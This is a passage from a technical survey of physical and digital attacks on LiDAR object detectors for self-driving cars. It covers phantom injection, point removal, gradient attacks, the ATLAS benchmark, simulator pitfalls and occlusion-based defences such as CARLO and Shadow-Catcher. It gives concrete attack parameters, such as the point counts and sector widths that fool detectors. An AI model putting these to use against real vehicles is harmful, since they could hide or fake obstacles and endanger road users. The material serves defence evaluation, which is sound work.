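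Suppose the centre of a car 20 m away is at an azimuth of 3 degrees and an elevation of −3 degrees. A 50-degree sector centred on the car runs from −22 to 28 degrees in azimuth and from −11 to 5 degrees in elevation. The rear of the car is 5.2 degrees wide and 4.3 degrees high, so it lies entirely inside the sector. At a removal rate of 90%, a car of 277 points keeps about 28, give or take 5. An untouched car has about 28 points at a distance of about 63 m, where detectors often still find cars. At a removal rate of 97%, the car would keep about 8 points, and at 100% it would keep none.

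Sato and colleagues' equipment sometimes missed the LiDAR's pulse, so Zhang and colleagues decide at random whether the attack fires in each scan, with a probability that depends on the distance to the target. They calculate the attack success rate (ASR) only from the scans in which it fired. If an attack fired in 80% of attempts and hid the car in half of those scans, the reported ASR would be 0.50, but the attack would have hidden the car in only 40% of attempts.

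Deleting all the targeted points is also a simplification, because HFR leaves scattered points behind. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) imitates HFR by shifting points along their rays, and uses deletion only for A-HFR and for the attack that exploits the sensor's minimum distance.

### An early attack with 60 points

In 2020, Sun and colleagues used modified recordings to explain why detectors could mistake a few dozen points for a car. They suspected that detectors had learned to accept distant and half-hidden cars with few points, but had not learned that a nearby car in plain view should have many.

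They tested this by copying 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI scans and moving each to a clear spot 5 to 8 m ahead of the vehicle. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN, which use three different designs, still detected every car. Confidence changed by less than 10% for 99.5% of the cars. The detectors also found all 100 cars in a second test, which used cars taken from more than 30 m away. One set of 38 points, less than 5 degrees wide when placed 6 m ahead, fooled all three detectors.

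The group used this to design an attack that needs no knowledge of the detector. They collected 100 sets of 5 to 200 points from real cars and made another 100 by simulating a LiDAR scan of a 3D car model. They then moved each set to 5 to 8 m ahead, aligned every point with the nearest laser ray and merged the result with a KITTI scan. Across about 15,000 scans, attacks with more than 60 injected points succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, and those with more than 80 points succeeded about 85% of the time. The simulated points worked about as well as those from real cars.

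These rates were measured in software, and the group tried the attack with a real laser only in preliminary laboratory experiments. They based their limits on the attacker on a 16-laser sensor, but KITTI was recorded with a 64-laser sensor. They also counted an attack as successful if the detector found a vehicle at the target location with confidence above its usual threshold. That rule is easier to satisfy than an IoU of 0.7, so their 80% can't be compared directly with an ASR from ATLAS.

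They also attacked PointPillars and PointRCNN at different stages of training, and the attack succeeded more often as the detectors became more accurate.

### ATLAS and the nine detectors

To test whether newer detectors have the same weakness, Zhang and colleagues made twelve attacked versions of Waymo's validation drives. Six contain phantoms, with three point counts (100–200, 300–500 and 500–1,000) for each of the two kinds of movement. The other six contain removal attacks, each with a different sector width. The benchmark's 460,000 scans therefore come from fewer than 40,000 real ones.

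The table gives ASR for the largest phantoms and for two of the removal settings. The mAP column shows the score on clean data at Waymo's L2 level, which includes objects with five or fewer points.

| Detector | Input | Clean mAP | Vehicle-fixed phantom | World-fixed phantom | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet | 1 scan and cameras | 68.6 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
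| PHiM | 1 scan, processed in sectors | 68.7 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 scans | 69.1 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 scan | 69.9 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 scan | 74.0 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 scans | 74.7 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

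Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger detectors resist removal attacks better but are easier to fool with phantoms. When they ranked the nine detectors by resistance to each kind of attack, the two rankings were nearly opposite (R² = 0.87).

PTT had the same mAP (74.9) under the hardest world-fixed injection as on clean data, even though half of the attacks (an ASR of 0.50) made it report a car that wasn't there. Raising the confidence threshold would not remove all such phantoms, because for most detectors and settings at least a fifth of them had a confidence above 0.7.

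A detector's vulnerability to world-fixed phantoms seems to depend more on how many scans it combines than on its accuracy. In the table, the four detectors with the highest ASR for these phantoms are the four that combine several scans. DSVT uses one scan and is almost as accurate as PTT, but its ASR is 0.37, well below the 0.45 of the much less accurate CenterPoint-4f. Giving CenterPoint four scans instead of one raised its clean mAP by 3.4 and its ASR for phantoms from 0.32 to 0.45, but lowered its ASR for wide-sector removal from 0.77 to 0.59. The four multi-scan detectors aren't independent evidence, however, because PTT and both versions of MSF start from boxes proposed by CenterPoint-4f. Accuracy may also play some part, since Sun and colleagues saw vulnerability rise with accuracy while the detector's design stayed the same.

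Small differences in ASR between detectors are weak evidence of a real difference. A 20-second drive has room for only three attacks, so each injection setting contains about 585 separate phantoms, and neighbouring scans of the same phantom are very similar. If all the scans of a phantom succeeded or failed together, an ASR near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.02.

The cameras gave LoGoNet no clear protection from phantoms, even though a laser phantom doesn't appear in camera images. Zhang and colleagues point out that LoGoNet uses the images to enrich the LiDAR data but doesn't check whether the two agree.

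The success of a removal attack depends more on the share of points deleted than on the width of the sector. Almost every attack worked at 20 degrees, where the software deletes all the car's points. At 60 degrees, where a tenth of the points remain, the multi-scan detectors still found the car about half the time or slightly less.

Using earlier scans gave the detectors only limited protection. Under the 40-degree removal attack, the ASR for CenterPoint-4f rose from 0 to about 0.47 in the first attacked scan and reached about 0.9 when all four of its scans were affected. It then fell to about 0.15 when the newest scan was clean, although the other three were still attacked. PTT's ASR similarly dropped from about 0.85 to 0.10. These detectors rely mostly on the current scan, so an attacker has to keep the attack going. An average over all the attacked scans will combine the attack's weaker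 early effect with its stronger later effect.

Zhang and colleagues haven't checked the ranking of the detectors with a real laser, and the ranking could change on hardware that misplaces points or leaves stray ones behind.

### Ground-truth sampling as a possible cause

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a common training method makes detectors vulnerable to phantoms. Ground-truth sampling copies the points of labelled objects into other training scenes to show the detector more cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The pasted objects often break the rules of a real scan, for instance by appearing where another object should hide them. Training therefore rewards the detector for finding cars that have been inserted into a point cloud, which is how an injection attack creates phantoms.

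The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The group considered one alternative, that detectors with a memory carry false points from scan to scan, so the error builds up. To distinguish between the two explanations, they built a memory module, Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), and added it to PHiM. LOT predicts which parts of the scene should contain objects, compares the prediction with the current data and filters out doubtful regions before the detector looks for objects.

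They trained PHiM with and without LOT on a twentieth of the Waymo data and tested both on a fifth of the attacked data. LOT lowered the ASR in all six removal settings, by between 0.03 and 4.6 percentage points. It raised the ASR in five of the six injection settings and lowered it from 0.282 to 0.275 for the largest vehicle-fixed phantom. The average change across all six injection settings was an increase of 2.4 percentage points.

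The group argue that errors building up over time are unlikely to explain the rise, because LOT works on the input before detection, and that this supports ground-truth sampling as the cause. But the experiment changed the memory, not the training method. LOT also raised the clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, so the two versions differed in general accuracy. A direct test would train the same detector with and without ground-truth sampling and attack both versions, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports one.

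If a detector was trained with ground-truth sampling and the phantoms come from the same drives as its training data, it may have already learned to find those exact cars in places where they don't belong. Phantoms should come from drives that were not used to train either the detector or the defence.

### Attacks calculated from the detector

Many robustness studies base their attacks on the detector instead of the laser. The attacker has a copy of the detector and calculates its gradient, which shows how the detection error would change if each point moved slightly. Software then moves, deletes or adds the points that increase this error most. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a software framework for testing detectors, includes all three types of change.

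The largest comparison of this kind is by Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, a different group from the one behind ATLAS. Their attack moves the whole point cloud X in small steps:

X_next = clip(X − a · ∇J / ‖∇J‖), with J = −L + λD

L is the detection error, D is the size of the change and λ is the weight the attacker gives to keeping the change small. Lowering J raises the detection error. The step length is a, and "clip" pulls back any point that has moved farther than a set limit from its original position. The strongest version took 40 steps with a limit of up to 10 cm.

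On KITTI, an attack within that 10 cm limit cut the mAP of PointPillars from 67.2 to 4.9. Across eight detectors, mAP under this attack averaged 47% of the clean value. The average was 63% when the attack instead deleted the most influential 2% of points, and 82% when it added 164 points.

A detector may score well against this attack only because the attack is badly suited to it. Voxel detectors often average the points in each block, so every point in a block has the same gradient and the attack can't move them separately. Moved points can also cross into another block, which makes the calculated gradient unreliable. At a limit of 7 cm, the standard attack slightly improved the performance of the detector SECOND. Zhang, Hou and Yuan had to reverse the direction of movement to reduce it, and SECOND then kept 71% of its mAP at the 10 cm limit. When they attacked SECOND with scans designed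 to fool PointRCNN, it kept only 50%.

The ranking of detectors can even reverse, so calling one detector "more robust" than another means little without naming the attack. PointPillars was the most vulnerable of the eight detectors to moved points in that study. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors with different attack algorithms on nuScenes and Waymo data, and found PointPillars the most resistant to moved points. On nuScenes, PointPillars lost only 10% of its AP for cars when points were moved, while CenterPoint lost 66%. When points were added, PointPillars lost 85% and CenterPoint lost 4%.

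Chandorkar and colleagues also tried LiDAttack, which searches for damaging changes using only the detector's outputs. It typically reduced AP by less than 2.6%, and they conclude that the detectors are robust to attacks without inside knowledge. That conclusion is too broad, because the attacks in ATLAS don't use the detector at all, yet the removal attacks among them hid almost every target at 20 degrees.

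Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) argue in *Hi-ALPS* that a carefully optimised attack can't show whether a detector is weak or the attack is unusually strong. They therefore tested six detectors with changes that need no gradient, arranged in levels of increasing difficulty. Level 1 moves random points in random directions. Level 2 moves random points towards the object's centre, and level 3 does the same to its outer points. Level 4 adds or deletes points at random, and level 5 adds or deletes outer points. All six detectors withstood level 1, but none was robust to the higher levels.

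### Which changes could a real sensor report?

Zhang, Hou and Yuan argue that the changes their attacks make could plausibly occur without an attacker, because sensors make distance errors, dark surfaces and fog remove points, and nearby LiDARs add false ones. These effects do occur, but not selectively at the points that matter most to a particular detector.

The geometry is a bigger obstacle. Moving a point 10 cm sideways at a distance of 20 m changes its direction by 0.29 degrees, more than a full step on a sensor with 0.2-degree spacing. The sensor has no ray at most of these new positions. Moving a point 10 cm along its ray is possible, since it requires a timing change of only 0.67 nanoseconds. But the best measured injection on a VLP-16 had a random error of about 10 cm per point, as large as the entire movement the attack allows, so an attacker with that equipment could not reproduce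 the pattern.

| Change to the scan | Could the sensor report it? | Has an attacker produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Point moved along its ray | Yes | Yes, with errors of about 10 cm on a VLP-16; HFR moves points to random distances |
| Point moved off its ray | No | No |
| Extra point between rays | No | No |
| Extra point on a ray that already has one | Only in a mode that reports several returns | On a single-return sensor, the false point replaces the true one |
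| Chosen points deleted across the whole scene | Yes | Measured attacks clear a sector instead |
| Most points in a sector deleted | Yes | Yes |

Gradients can still be useful if the attack respects these limits. You and colleagues used them to find which parts of a car matter most to a detector, and averaged the results over many scenes into one map. Their attack divides the view of the target into sectors 1 degree wide, picks the most important ones and either deletes the points in them or moves those points along their own rays. Against cars 5 to 8 m away in nuScenes, attacking 20 chosen sectors hid 97% of the targets. The group also simulated HFR by attacking 20 sectors in the middle of the target, which hid 78%. For pedestrians in KITTI, attacking three chosen sectors hid 97%, compared with 74% for simulated HFR.

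The attack can work without the victim's detector. On KITTI, it hid 95% of cars from SECOND when it used a map made with PointPillars, compared with 88% when it used a map made with SECOND itself. Deleting the points and moving them gave almost the same results once the attack had chosen the sectors.

All of these tests were digital. You and colleagues allowed for aiming errors of up to 5 degrees, and the success rate stayed above 94% within the range they considered realistic. They derived that range by converting Sato and colleagues' errors of 10 and 35 cm into angles, but those errors were in distance along the ray. No one has measured how accurately a laser could target single 1-degree sectors on a moving vehicle. The attack is most relevant to A-HFR, because an attacker who needs fewer sectors can fire for less time and keep the laser from overheating.

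## Building simulated scenes with known ground truth

A simulator lets the tester change the street, sensor and speed, which are fixed in a recorded drive, and it can record which surface produced each return. But the tester has to decide how the virtual sensor measures distance, loses returns and reports brightness. The simulator's default settings are often poor choices, and a poor choice can make a defence look much better or worse than it is.

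### Hand-built and reconstructed worlds

CARLA and most other driving simulators use worlds that artists have modelled by hand. The simulator stores the exact shape and position of every object, and a script can fill the streets with traffic. Objects that the artists leave out can affect the test. For example, a test in a town without hedges or shop windows will not reveal the false alarms that these cause.

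The alternative is to rebuild the world from real drives. Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this in *LiDARsim*, estimating that having artists build a world costs thousands of dollars per city block. They drove through each area about three times, aligned the scans and removed moving objects. They turned the combined points into small flat discs, at most one for each 4 cm cube of space. Each disc keeps the brightness the LiDAR measured, along with the distance and angle of the measurement. For vehicles, they merged the points inside labelled boxes over 25-second clips and filled in the unseen side by mirroring the visible one. This gave them over 25,000 vehicles, including vans with trailers and cars with an open boot.

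More recent simulators fit a model to one recorded scene and use it to calculate what a LiDAR would measure from other positions. *NIDAR* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) discusses several, including NeRF-LiDAR, UniSim and the real-time LiDAR-RT. Many such methods need real brightness measurements and a separate fit for every scene, so they are hard to use for streets that nobody has recorded.

Reconstructed worlds are more varied than hand-built ones, but their ground truth is weaker. The simulator can identify which disc a ray hit, but someone still has to label that disc as part of a hedge or a window. Parts of the world may also be guesses, such as the unseen side of a car, filled in by mirroring the visible side. A hand-built world is usually easier to use for a test that scores single returns.

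### Scan pattern

CARLA's LiDAR casts a ray for each measurement and places a point where the ray hits a surface. CARLA's *Sensors reference* gives the number of rays per laser in each simulation step:

n = points per second / (steps per second × number of lasers)

CARLA's default LiDAR sensor has 32 lasers and produces 56,000 points per second. At ten simulation steps and ten turns per second, each laser fires 175 rays per turn, or one every 2.06 degrees. The lasers cover 40 degrees vertically, so they are about 1.29 degrees apart. The default maximum range is 10 m, so a car 20 m away would not appear. If the range were extended, about 8 rays would hit the rear of that car, which received 277 points in the earlier example. CARLA also drops 45% of rays at random by default, which would leave 4 or 5 points.

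To match an Ouster sensor with 64 beams and 1,024 steps per turn at ten turns per second, a tester needs to simulate 64 × 1,024 × 10 = 655,360 points per second. For the vertical layout, the tester can set only the number of lasers and their highest and lowest angles, so simulating a sensor with unevenly spaced lasers requires changing the simulator's code.

The LiDAR's rotation rate must also equal the number of simulation steps per second. If the simulator runs at 20 steps per second and the LiDAR rotates ten times per second, each output covers only half a circle. A defence that compares successive outputs would then detect objects vanishing and returning even when there is no attack.

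### Motion during a scan

A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h moves 1.7 m in the tenth of a second its LiDAR takes to complete a turn, so the first and last rays of a real scan start 1.7 m apart. Other vehicles also move during the scan. Defences that compare scans have to correct for this motion, and an imperfect correction can make a genuine object seem to jump.

CARLA doesn't update the world within a simulation step, so every point in a one-step scan shows the same moment. The scan therefore lacks the distortion caused by movement during a real scan, which can trigger false alarms. Manivasagam and colleagues simulate this movement by moving each ray's starting point with the vehicle and updating the positions of other objects 360 times per sensor rotation. A tester can approximate this more coarsely in CARLA by running 100 steps per second and joining ten outputs into one scan. Each output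 then covers 36 degrees, and a vehicle at 60 km/h moves 17 cm between outputs.

Timing within the scan also matters for A-HFR, which fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the target. A simulation of that attack needs to model when the LiDAR emits each ray.

### Range noise and lost returns

CARLA can add random distance errors along each ray, but the default is zero, so simulated walls are perfectly flat. Injected points with the 10 cm error measured on the VLP-16 would stand out against them, and a defence that looks for rough surfaces would seem to work very well. A standard deviation of 2 cm, which Rife and Li measured on a real wall, is a more sensible setting.

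A noise setting alone can't reproduce some sensor errors. A simulated ray has no width, so it can't land partly on a car and partly on the wall behind it, as a real beam can. Phadke, Dipto and Rana (2025), in *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments*, list these mixed returns among the effects missing from their simulated data, along with range noise, lost returns and echoes that arrive by several paths. They warn that an algorithm developed on clean simulated data can fail on a real sensor.

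Lost returns matter most for removal attacks, because a defence may look for the hole that the attack leaves, and real scans already have plenty of holes. Manivasagam and colleagues found about 10% fewer points in real scans than in simulated ones, partly because echoes from dark or steeply angled surfaces can be too weak to detect. Rays also usually pass through car windows without producing a detectable return. They therefore trained a neural network on real scans to predict which rays would produce no detectable return.

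CARLA's default loss of 45% is much higher, but the missing rays are scattered at random. The chance of losing every ray in a given 5 by 5 block is 0.45²⁵, or about 2 in a billion. A real car window close to the sensor can easily leave a hole of that size. A defence that treats every large hole as an attack would raise almost no false alarms from CARLA's random losses but many in real traffic.

### Surface brightness

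CARLA calculates a return's brightness, which it calls intensity, from distance alone:

I = e^(−a·d)

CARLA calculates the intensity of a LiDAR return as I = e^(−ad), where d is the distance in metres and a is the loss per metre, 0.004 by default. This gives 0.96 at 10 m, 0.82 at 50 m and 0.67 at 100 m. The code in *RayCastLidar.cpp* has no term for the material or angle of the surface, so a black tyre and a white wall 50 m away both get 0.82.

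By default, CARLA also starts to drop faint points when their intensity I falls below 0.8, which happens at 56 m. At 100 m, this removes about 6.5% of the points that remain after the random losses.

**A defence that uses brightness cannot be tested meaningfully with this model**, because its score depends entirely on how the tester sets the phantom's brightness. Suppose a laser phantom appears 20 m away and the tester gives its points a brightness of 1.0. Genuine points at that distance all have the same brightness, 0.92, so a simple rule separates the two perfectly. If the tester instead applies CARLA's formula to the phantom, its points have the same brightness as genuine ones, and brightness cannot be used to tell them apart.

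Other simulators offer even less. The LiDAR in the simulator Project AirSim does not simulate brightness, according to IAMAI Simulations' documentation page *Lidar sensor*. The LiDAR that Phadke and colleagues used in the robot simulator CoppeliaSim outputs only positions by default.

A more realistic model has to include the surface. Zhang, Yin and colleagues describe a measured brightness as

I = g · ρ · A + η

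where g is the sensor's gain, ρ is the reflectivity of the material at the laser's wavelength and angle, A is the loss due to distance and geometry, and η is noise. CARLA has a second type of LiDAR, the semantic LiDAR, which outputs the object that each ray hit and the cosine of the angle at which it hit. A tester can use these to calculate brightness, but has to supply the reflectivity of each surface, since the label "car" says nothing about its paint.

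NIDAR estimates brightness from colour images instead. Its developers trained it on 17 Waymo drives and connected it to two graphics-based simulators. They describe its output as "intensity-like" and have not yet validated it on a real sensor. NIDAR covers only ordinary surfaces, so the tester still needs measurements of the attack's brightness.

### The attack model

A simulated laser attack should work on rays, just like an attack added to a recording. For each ray, the software needs to:

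1. Take the distance and brightness of the genuine echo, if there is one.
2. Decide whether an attack pulse reaches the receiver in time, and calculate its apparent distance with realistic timing errors.
3. Choose which echo the sensor reports, according to its return mode.
4. Save the origin of the reported return and any genuine return that it replaced.

The list of rays must include those that hit nothing. CARLA produces no point for a ray aimed at the sky, but an attacker can still inject a point there.

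CARLA needs additional physics to simulate mirrors. Bouferroum and colleagues note that its ray casting assumes diffuse surfaces, which scatter light in all directions, so it produces no mirror returns. A mirror beside a CARLA road would look like an ordinary board. An earlier simulation of the mirror attack, by Yahia and colleagues, got around this by adding a random cluster of points where the phantom should appear. The points did not follow the sensor's rays, had no brightness model and did not replace any genuine returns. This may be enough to see whether a vehicle brakes, but it can't test a defence that judges individual returns.

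### What simulation adds to a test

If every return in a simulated scan is labelled with its true origin, a tester can count exactly how many false points a defence removed and how many genuine ones it removed by mistake. CARLA's semantic LiDAR provides these labels for ordinary objects, but its scans have no noise, lost returns or brightness. It is best to add these effects to the labelled scan afterwards, because running an ordinary LiDAR alongside would produce a second scan whose points don't match the labels one to one.

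The tester can repeat a drive with the attack switched off and everything else unchanged. Bouferroum and colleagues ran 27 such drives, with 4,844 scans. These drives used the same street as the attack, which separate recordings of normal traffic rarely do.

The random noise also has to match between the twin scenes with and without the attack. CARLA's *LidarDescription.h* has a random seed setting, but using the same seed may not be enough, because CARLA draws random numbers for detected points in sequence. If a physical object used in the attack changes how many rays hit something, all later points get different numbers. Storing a fixed error for each ray in each scan avoids this. In a closed-loop test, the twins also stop matching once the vehicle reacts to the attack.

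In simulation, a tester can change one property at a time, such as the speed or the number of lasers. Bouferroum and colleagues made 53 simulated drives at different speeds and 32 with different numbers of lasers. Their vehicle left the road in the turn at 20 km/h, so they moved the faster drives to a straight route. Any difference between slow and fast drives could therefore be partly due to the route. They also built all the simulated scenes at a single junction, so even thousands of scans provide little evidence of how the defence would work on other streets.

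Sato and colleagues caused collisions at 40 km/h in simulation, which would have been dangerous to stage, and ran their physical crash test at only 5 km/h. In a closed-loop test, the result of the drive is the ground truth, because the vehicle either stopped for a real obstacle or hit it. Bouferroum and colleagues ran 80 closed-loop drives.

### An attack framework built on CARLA

*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) combines CARLA with the traffic simulator SUMO and with Artery, which simulates radio messages between vehicles. One configuration file sets up all three programs, and Artery synchronises their clocks. The framework can attack LiDAR data, falsify GPS positions and broadcast messages from vehicles that don't exist. It can also send its data to driving software through ROS 2, a widely used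 robotics system.

The group tested the LiDAR attacks on the SECOND detector using 3,000 scans (five minutes of driving) from a simulated 64-laser sensor in CARLA's Town06 map. The table shows how much of its mean average precision (mAP) without attacks the detector kept under each attack.

| Attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move points | 98.8% (up to 1 cm) | 89.1% (up to 5 cm) | 73.2% (up to 10 cm) |
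| Delete the most influential points | 97.4% (0.1% of points) | 95.3% (0.5%) | 88.8% (1.5%) |
| Add 300 points near influential ones, then shift them | 95.2% (up to 10 cm) | 78.5% (up to 50 cm) | 77.1% (up to 1 m) |

These gradient attacks edit the coordinates directly, without keeping the changed points on the sensor's rays or removing the background behind an added point. The group measured how noticeable each attack was by its Chamfer distance, the average squared distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other scan. A small value doesn't mean that a sensor could produce the scan, because moving an isolated point 10 cm sideways, off every ray, gives the same Chamfer distance as moving it 10 cm along its ray.

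The CARLA results also differ from those on real recordings. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan used the same type of attack on SECOND with KITTI data and a limit of 7 cm, the detector's performance improved slightly. In CARLA, performance fell to 82.8% of its value without the attack. Differences in training or implementation could explain this, but the CARLA percentages may not apply to a real sensor.

The framework is useful for coordinating attacks on several systems at once. To test a LiDAR defence, researchers would need to replace the framework's attack module with one that works on rays.

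### One, two and three LiDARs

Many self-driving vehicles have several LiDARs, and driving software such as Autoware merges their points before detecting objects. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues tested whether the extra sensors protect against removal attacks. They used AWSIM Labs, a simulator made for Autoware, with a model of Tokyo's Shinjuku district and a virtual VLP-16.

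The group compared three arrangements: one LiDAR in the middle of the roof, two stacked about 7 cm apart, and three in a row, each 55 cm from the next. They recorded 3,115 scenes and then altered the points from the central LiDAR with two attacks. The Object Removal Attack (ORA) moved up to 400 of the target's points 1 to 3 m farther away. The Physical Removal Attack (PRA), the minimum-distance attack by Cao and colleagues, deleted a sector up to 40 degrees wide. They then ran Autoware's version of CenterPoint on the merged points to detect vehicles.

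| Reduction in ASR for vehicles, compared with one LiDAR | Two LiDARs | Three LiDARs |
|---|---|---|
| ORA, 400 points | about 75% | about 83% |
| PRA, 40 degrees | about 65% | about 83% |

The ORA figures are hard to reconcile with the group's other results. Vehicle recall fell to about 30% with one LiDAR but stayed above 99% with two or three. By the group's formula, recall above 99% both with and without the attack means an ASR of 1% or less, so the reduction in ASR should have been much larger than 83%. The group may have used different matching rules for recall and ASR.

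The pedestrian results provide very little evidence because recall with one LiDAR was below 5%. Lee and colleagues attribute this mainly to a detector that had not been adapted to simulated data. The reported 100% reduction in ASR for ORA is therefore based on the very few pedestrians that the detector could find in the first place. All the scenes also used the same vehicle model and the same pedestrian model.

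The benefit for vehicles is believable, but the test design almost guarantees it, because the attacker never touches the other LiDARs and they still provide a complete view of the car. A single laser beam might well reach both sensors when they are 7 cm apart, and HFR doesn't need to synchronise with either. Lee and colleagues leave attacks on several LiDARs to future work, so for now the result applies only to attacks on a single LiDAR.

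### Common failures and how to find them

Most mistakes in a simulated test are visible in the scans, and a tester can check for them before running any defence.

| Failure | How it shows in the data | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| False points placed off the sensor's rays | Angles between the sensor's fixed steps | A simple grid check catches the attack |
| Background left intact behind a phantom | False and genuine points on the same ray of a single-return sensor | Defences that check occlusion score too well |
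| Brightness based only on distance | All genuine points lie on one smooth curve | Brightness-based defences score perfectly or not at all |
| No range noise | Flat walls with no spread | Injected points look unusually rough |
| Only random lost returns | No large holes at windows or dark cars | Too few false alarms from defences that look for holes |
| Frozen scans | No distortion at high speed | Too few false alarms from defences that compare scans |
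| Default scan density | Fewer than ten points on a car at 20 m | The detector misses cars without an attack |
| Mismatched twins | Differences before the attack starts | The tester blames the attack for random changes |
| Detector not suited to simulated data | Low recall on clean scans | ASR depends on a handful of objects |

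## Defences that check whether a scan is physically possible

A phantom object can fool the detector and still be physically inconsistent with the rest of the scan. Laser light can't pass through a real car, so the car casts a shadow where the road behind it returns no points. A real car must also have been close by a tenth of a second earlier. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers built several defences on these rules. Most of them check the boxes that a detector has already drawn, so the detector needs no retraining.

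A defence's detection rate is the share of phantoms it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine objects or clean scans it flags. A false-alarm rate per object can't be compared with one per scan, because a scan with 30 genuine objects gives the defence 30 chances to raise a false alarm.

### CARLO: rays that pass through a car

Sun and colleagues designed CARLO in 2020 to stop attacks like their own, which used as few as 60 false points. In KITTI, a real car 5 to 8 m ahead has about 2,000 points. With a phantom of 60 points, about 1,940 rays would therefore pass through the "car" and hit whatever is behind it.

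CARLO measures this in two ways. Laser penetration detection looks at the frustum, the wedge of space that the box covers as seen from the sensor. It calculates the share of the frustum's points that lie behind the box:

g = N_behind / (N_in front + N_inside + N_behind)

If every ray returns an echo, the 60-point phantom has g = 1,940 / 2,000 = 0.97. A real car stops most of the rays, so its g is lower.

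Free space detection divides a detected object's bounding box into 25 cm cells and calculates f, the share of cells that a ray crossed before hitting anything. A box 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high has 768 cells. The rear of a real car hides most of these cells from the sensor, but if the object is a sparse phantom, rays cross most of them.

In the group's data, f separated real cars from phantoms even when the boxes were slightly misplaced, but it took about 100 ms per car to calculate. The penetration ratio took 5 ms. Its values for real and fake cars overlapped when the boxes were misplaced, because of points on the ground. CARLO therefore combines the two:

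1. Calculate g for each box the detector draws.
2. Accept the box if g is below a lower threshold, and reject it if g is above an upper one.
3. Calculate f for the boxes in between, and reject those with too much free space.

This takes 8.5 ms per car on average. Sun and colleagues estimated the normal ranges of f and g from real cars in KITTI's training data and 600 simulated phantoms.

In tests on modified KITTI recordings with phantoms of up to 200 points, CARLO cut the mean attack success rate (ASR) from about 80% to 5.5%. For the largest phantoms, the ASR fell from over 95% to below 9.5%. CARLO caught about 95% of the phantoms, and at least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were fake. The few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 m away.

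The 99.5% figure depends on every scan containing a phantom. Without any attack, every alarm would be false, and the same error rate would produce roughly one every 20 to 30 seconds at ten scans per second.

CARLO is weakest against dense phantoms. With 1,500 injected points, g in the example above falls to 0.25, and with 2,000 it falls to zero. Sun and colleagues conceded that software could no longer tell such a phantom from a real car, and said the vehicle should then brake. They considered such dense phantoms a future problem, but by 2023 Sato and colleagues could inject over 6,000 points into a VLP-16. CARLO's rule should be more useful on a sensor with pulse fingerprinting, where only about 100 points of a planned phantom get through.

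CARLO also struggles with small objects. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) tested it on pedestrians in *Shadow-Catcher* and found that the g values of real and fake pedestrians overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. The free-space test could not separate full pedestrian point sets from versions thinned to 60 points, because f was zero for most of the sets in both groups. A 0.8 by 0.6 by 1.75 m pedestrian box has only about 54 cells, so a few points can block most of it.

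### SVF: teaching the detector about occlusion

Sun and colleagues also built this physical rule into a detector. Their sequential view fusion (SVF) network starts from the range image, where a car and the object hiding part of it appear next to each other. In 3D space the two can be metres apart, which makes it harder for a detector to learn that the car is missing points because the object blocks them.

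SVF first uses a segmentation network to score how likely each point in the range image is to belong to a vehicle. It then attaches each score to the point's 3D position, and an ordinary detector such as PointPillars draws boxes from the scored points.

Sun and colleagues rebuilt two earlier networks that combine both views, MV3D and MVF, and found them as vulnerable as PointPillars because the 3D or top-down features dominated the result. SVF instead gives the detector a score that comes entirely from the range image.

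On the same modified KITTI recordings, SVF reduced the mean ASR to 2.3%. Attack points made for Apollo had average vehicle scores below 0.08, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. SVF requires retraining and reduces accuracy. On KITTI's moderate difficulty level, average precision fell from 76.9 to 74.1 for PointPillars and from 78.6 to 76.6 for PointRCNN. SVF has no separate alarm, so its mistakes show up as missed or extra cars. Like CARLO, it depends on phantoms being sparse.

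### Shadow-Catcher: the empty road behind an object

Hau and colleagues wanted a check that would also work for pedestrians and cyclists, so they used the shadow that a solid object leaves in the scan. They labelled 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found a shadow behind 98.3% of them. Most of the exceptions were directly in front of another object, such as a person in front of a van.

The length of the shadow follows from similar triangles. Suppose the sensor is at height H, and the far side of an object of height h is at distance d. A ray that just clears the top of the object has dropped H − h over the distance d, and has to drop another h to reach the road. The shadow length l is therefore

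l = d · h / (H − h)

With the sensor at 1.8 m, an object 0.9 m high at 10 m casts a shadow of 10 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 10 m. At the same distance, an object 1.5 m high casts a shadow of 10 × 1.5 / 0.3 = 50 m. If the detector's box for the second object is 10 cm too tall, the calculated length rises from 50 m to 80 m. An object as tall as the sensor or taller hides the road behind it out to the sensor's maximum range.

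A sparse phantom doesn't leave a full shadow, because on a single-return sensor each false point removes only the true point behind it. With the ray spacing of the earlier example (0.2 by 0.4 degrees) and an empty road, the 10 m shadow behind an object 1.8 m wide would cover about 650 ground points. A 200-point phantom can remove at most 200 of them, so at least about 450 remain that a real object would have blocked.

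Shadow-Catcher checks each box in three phases:

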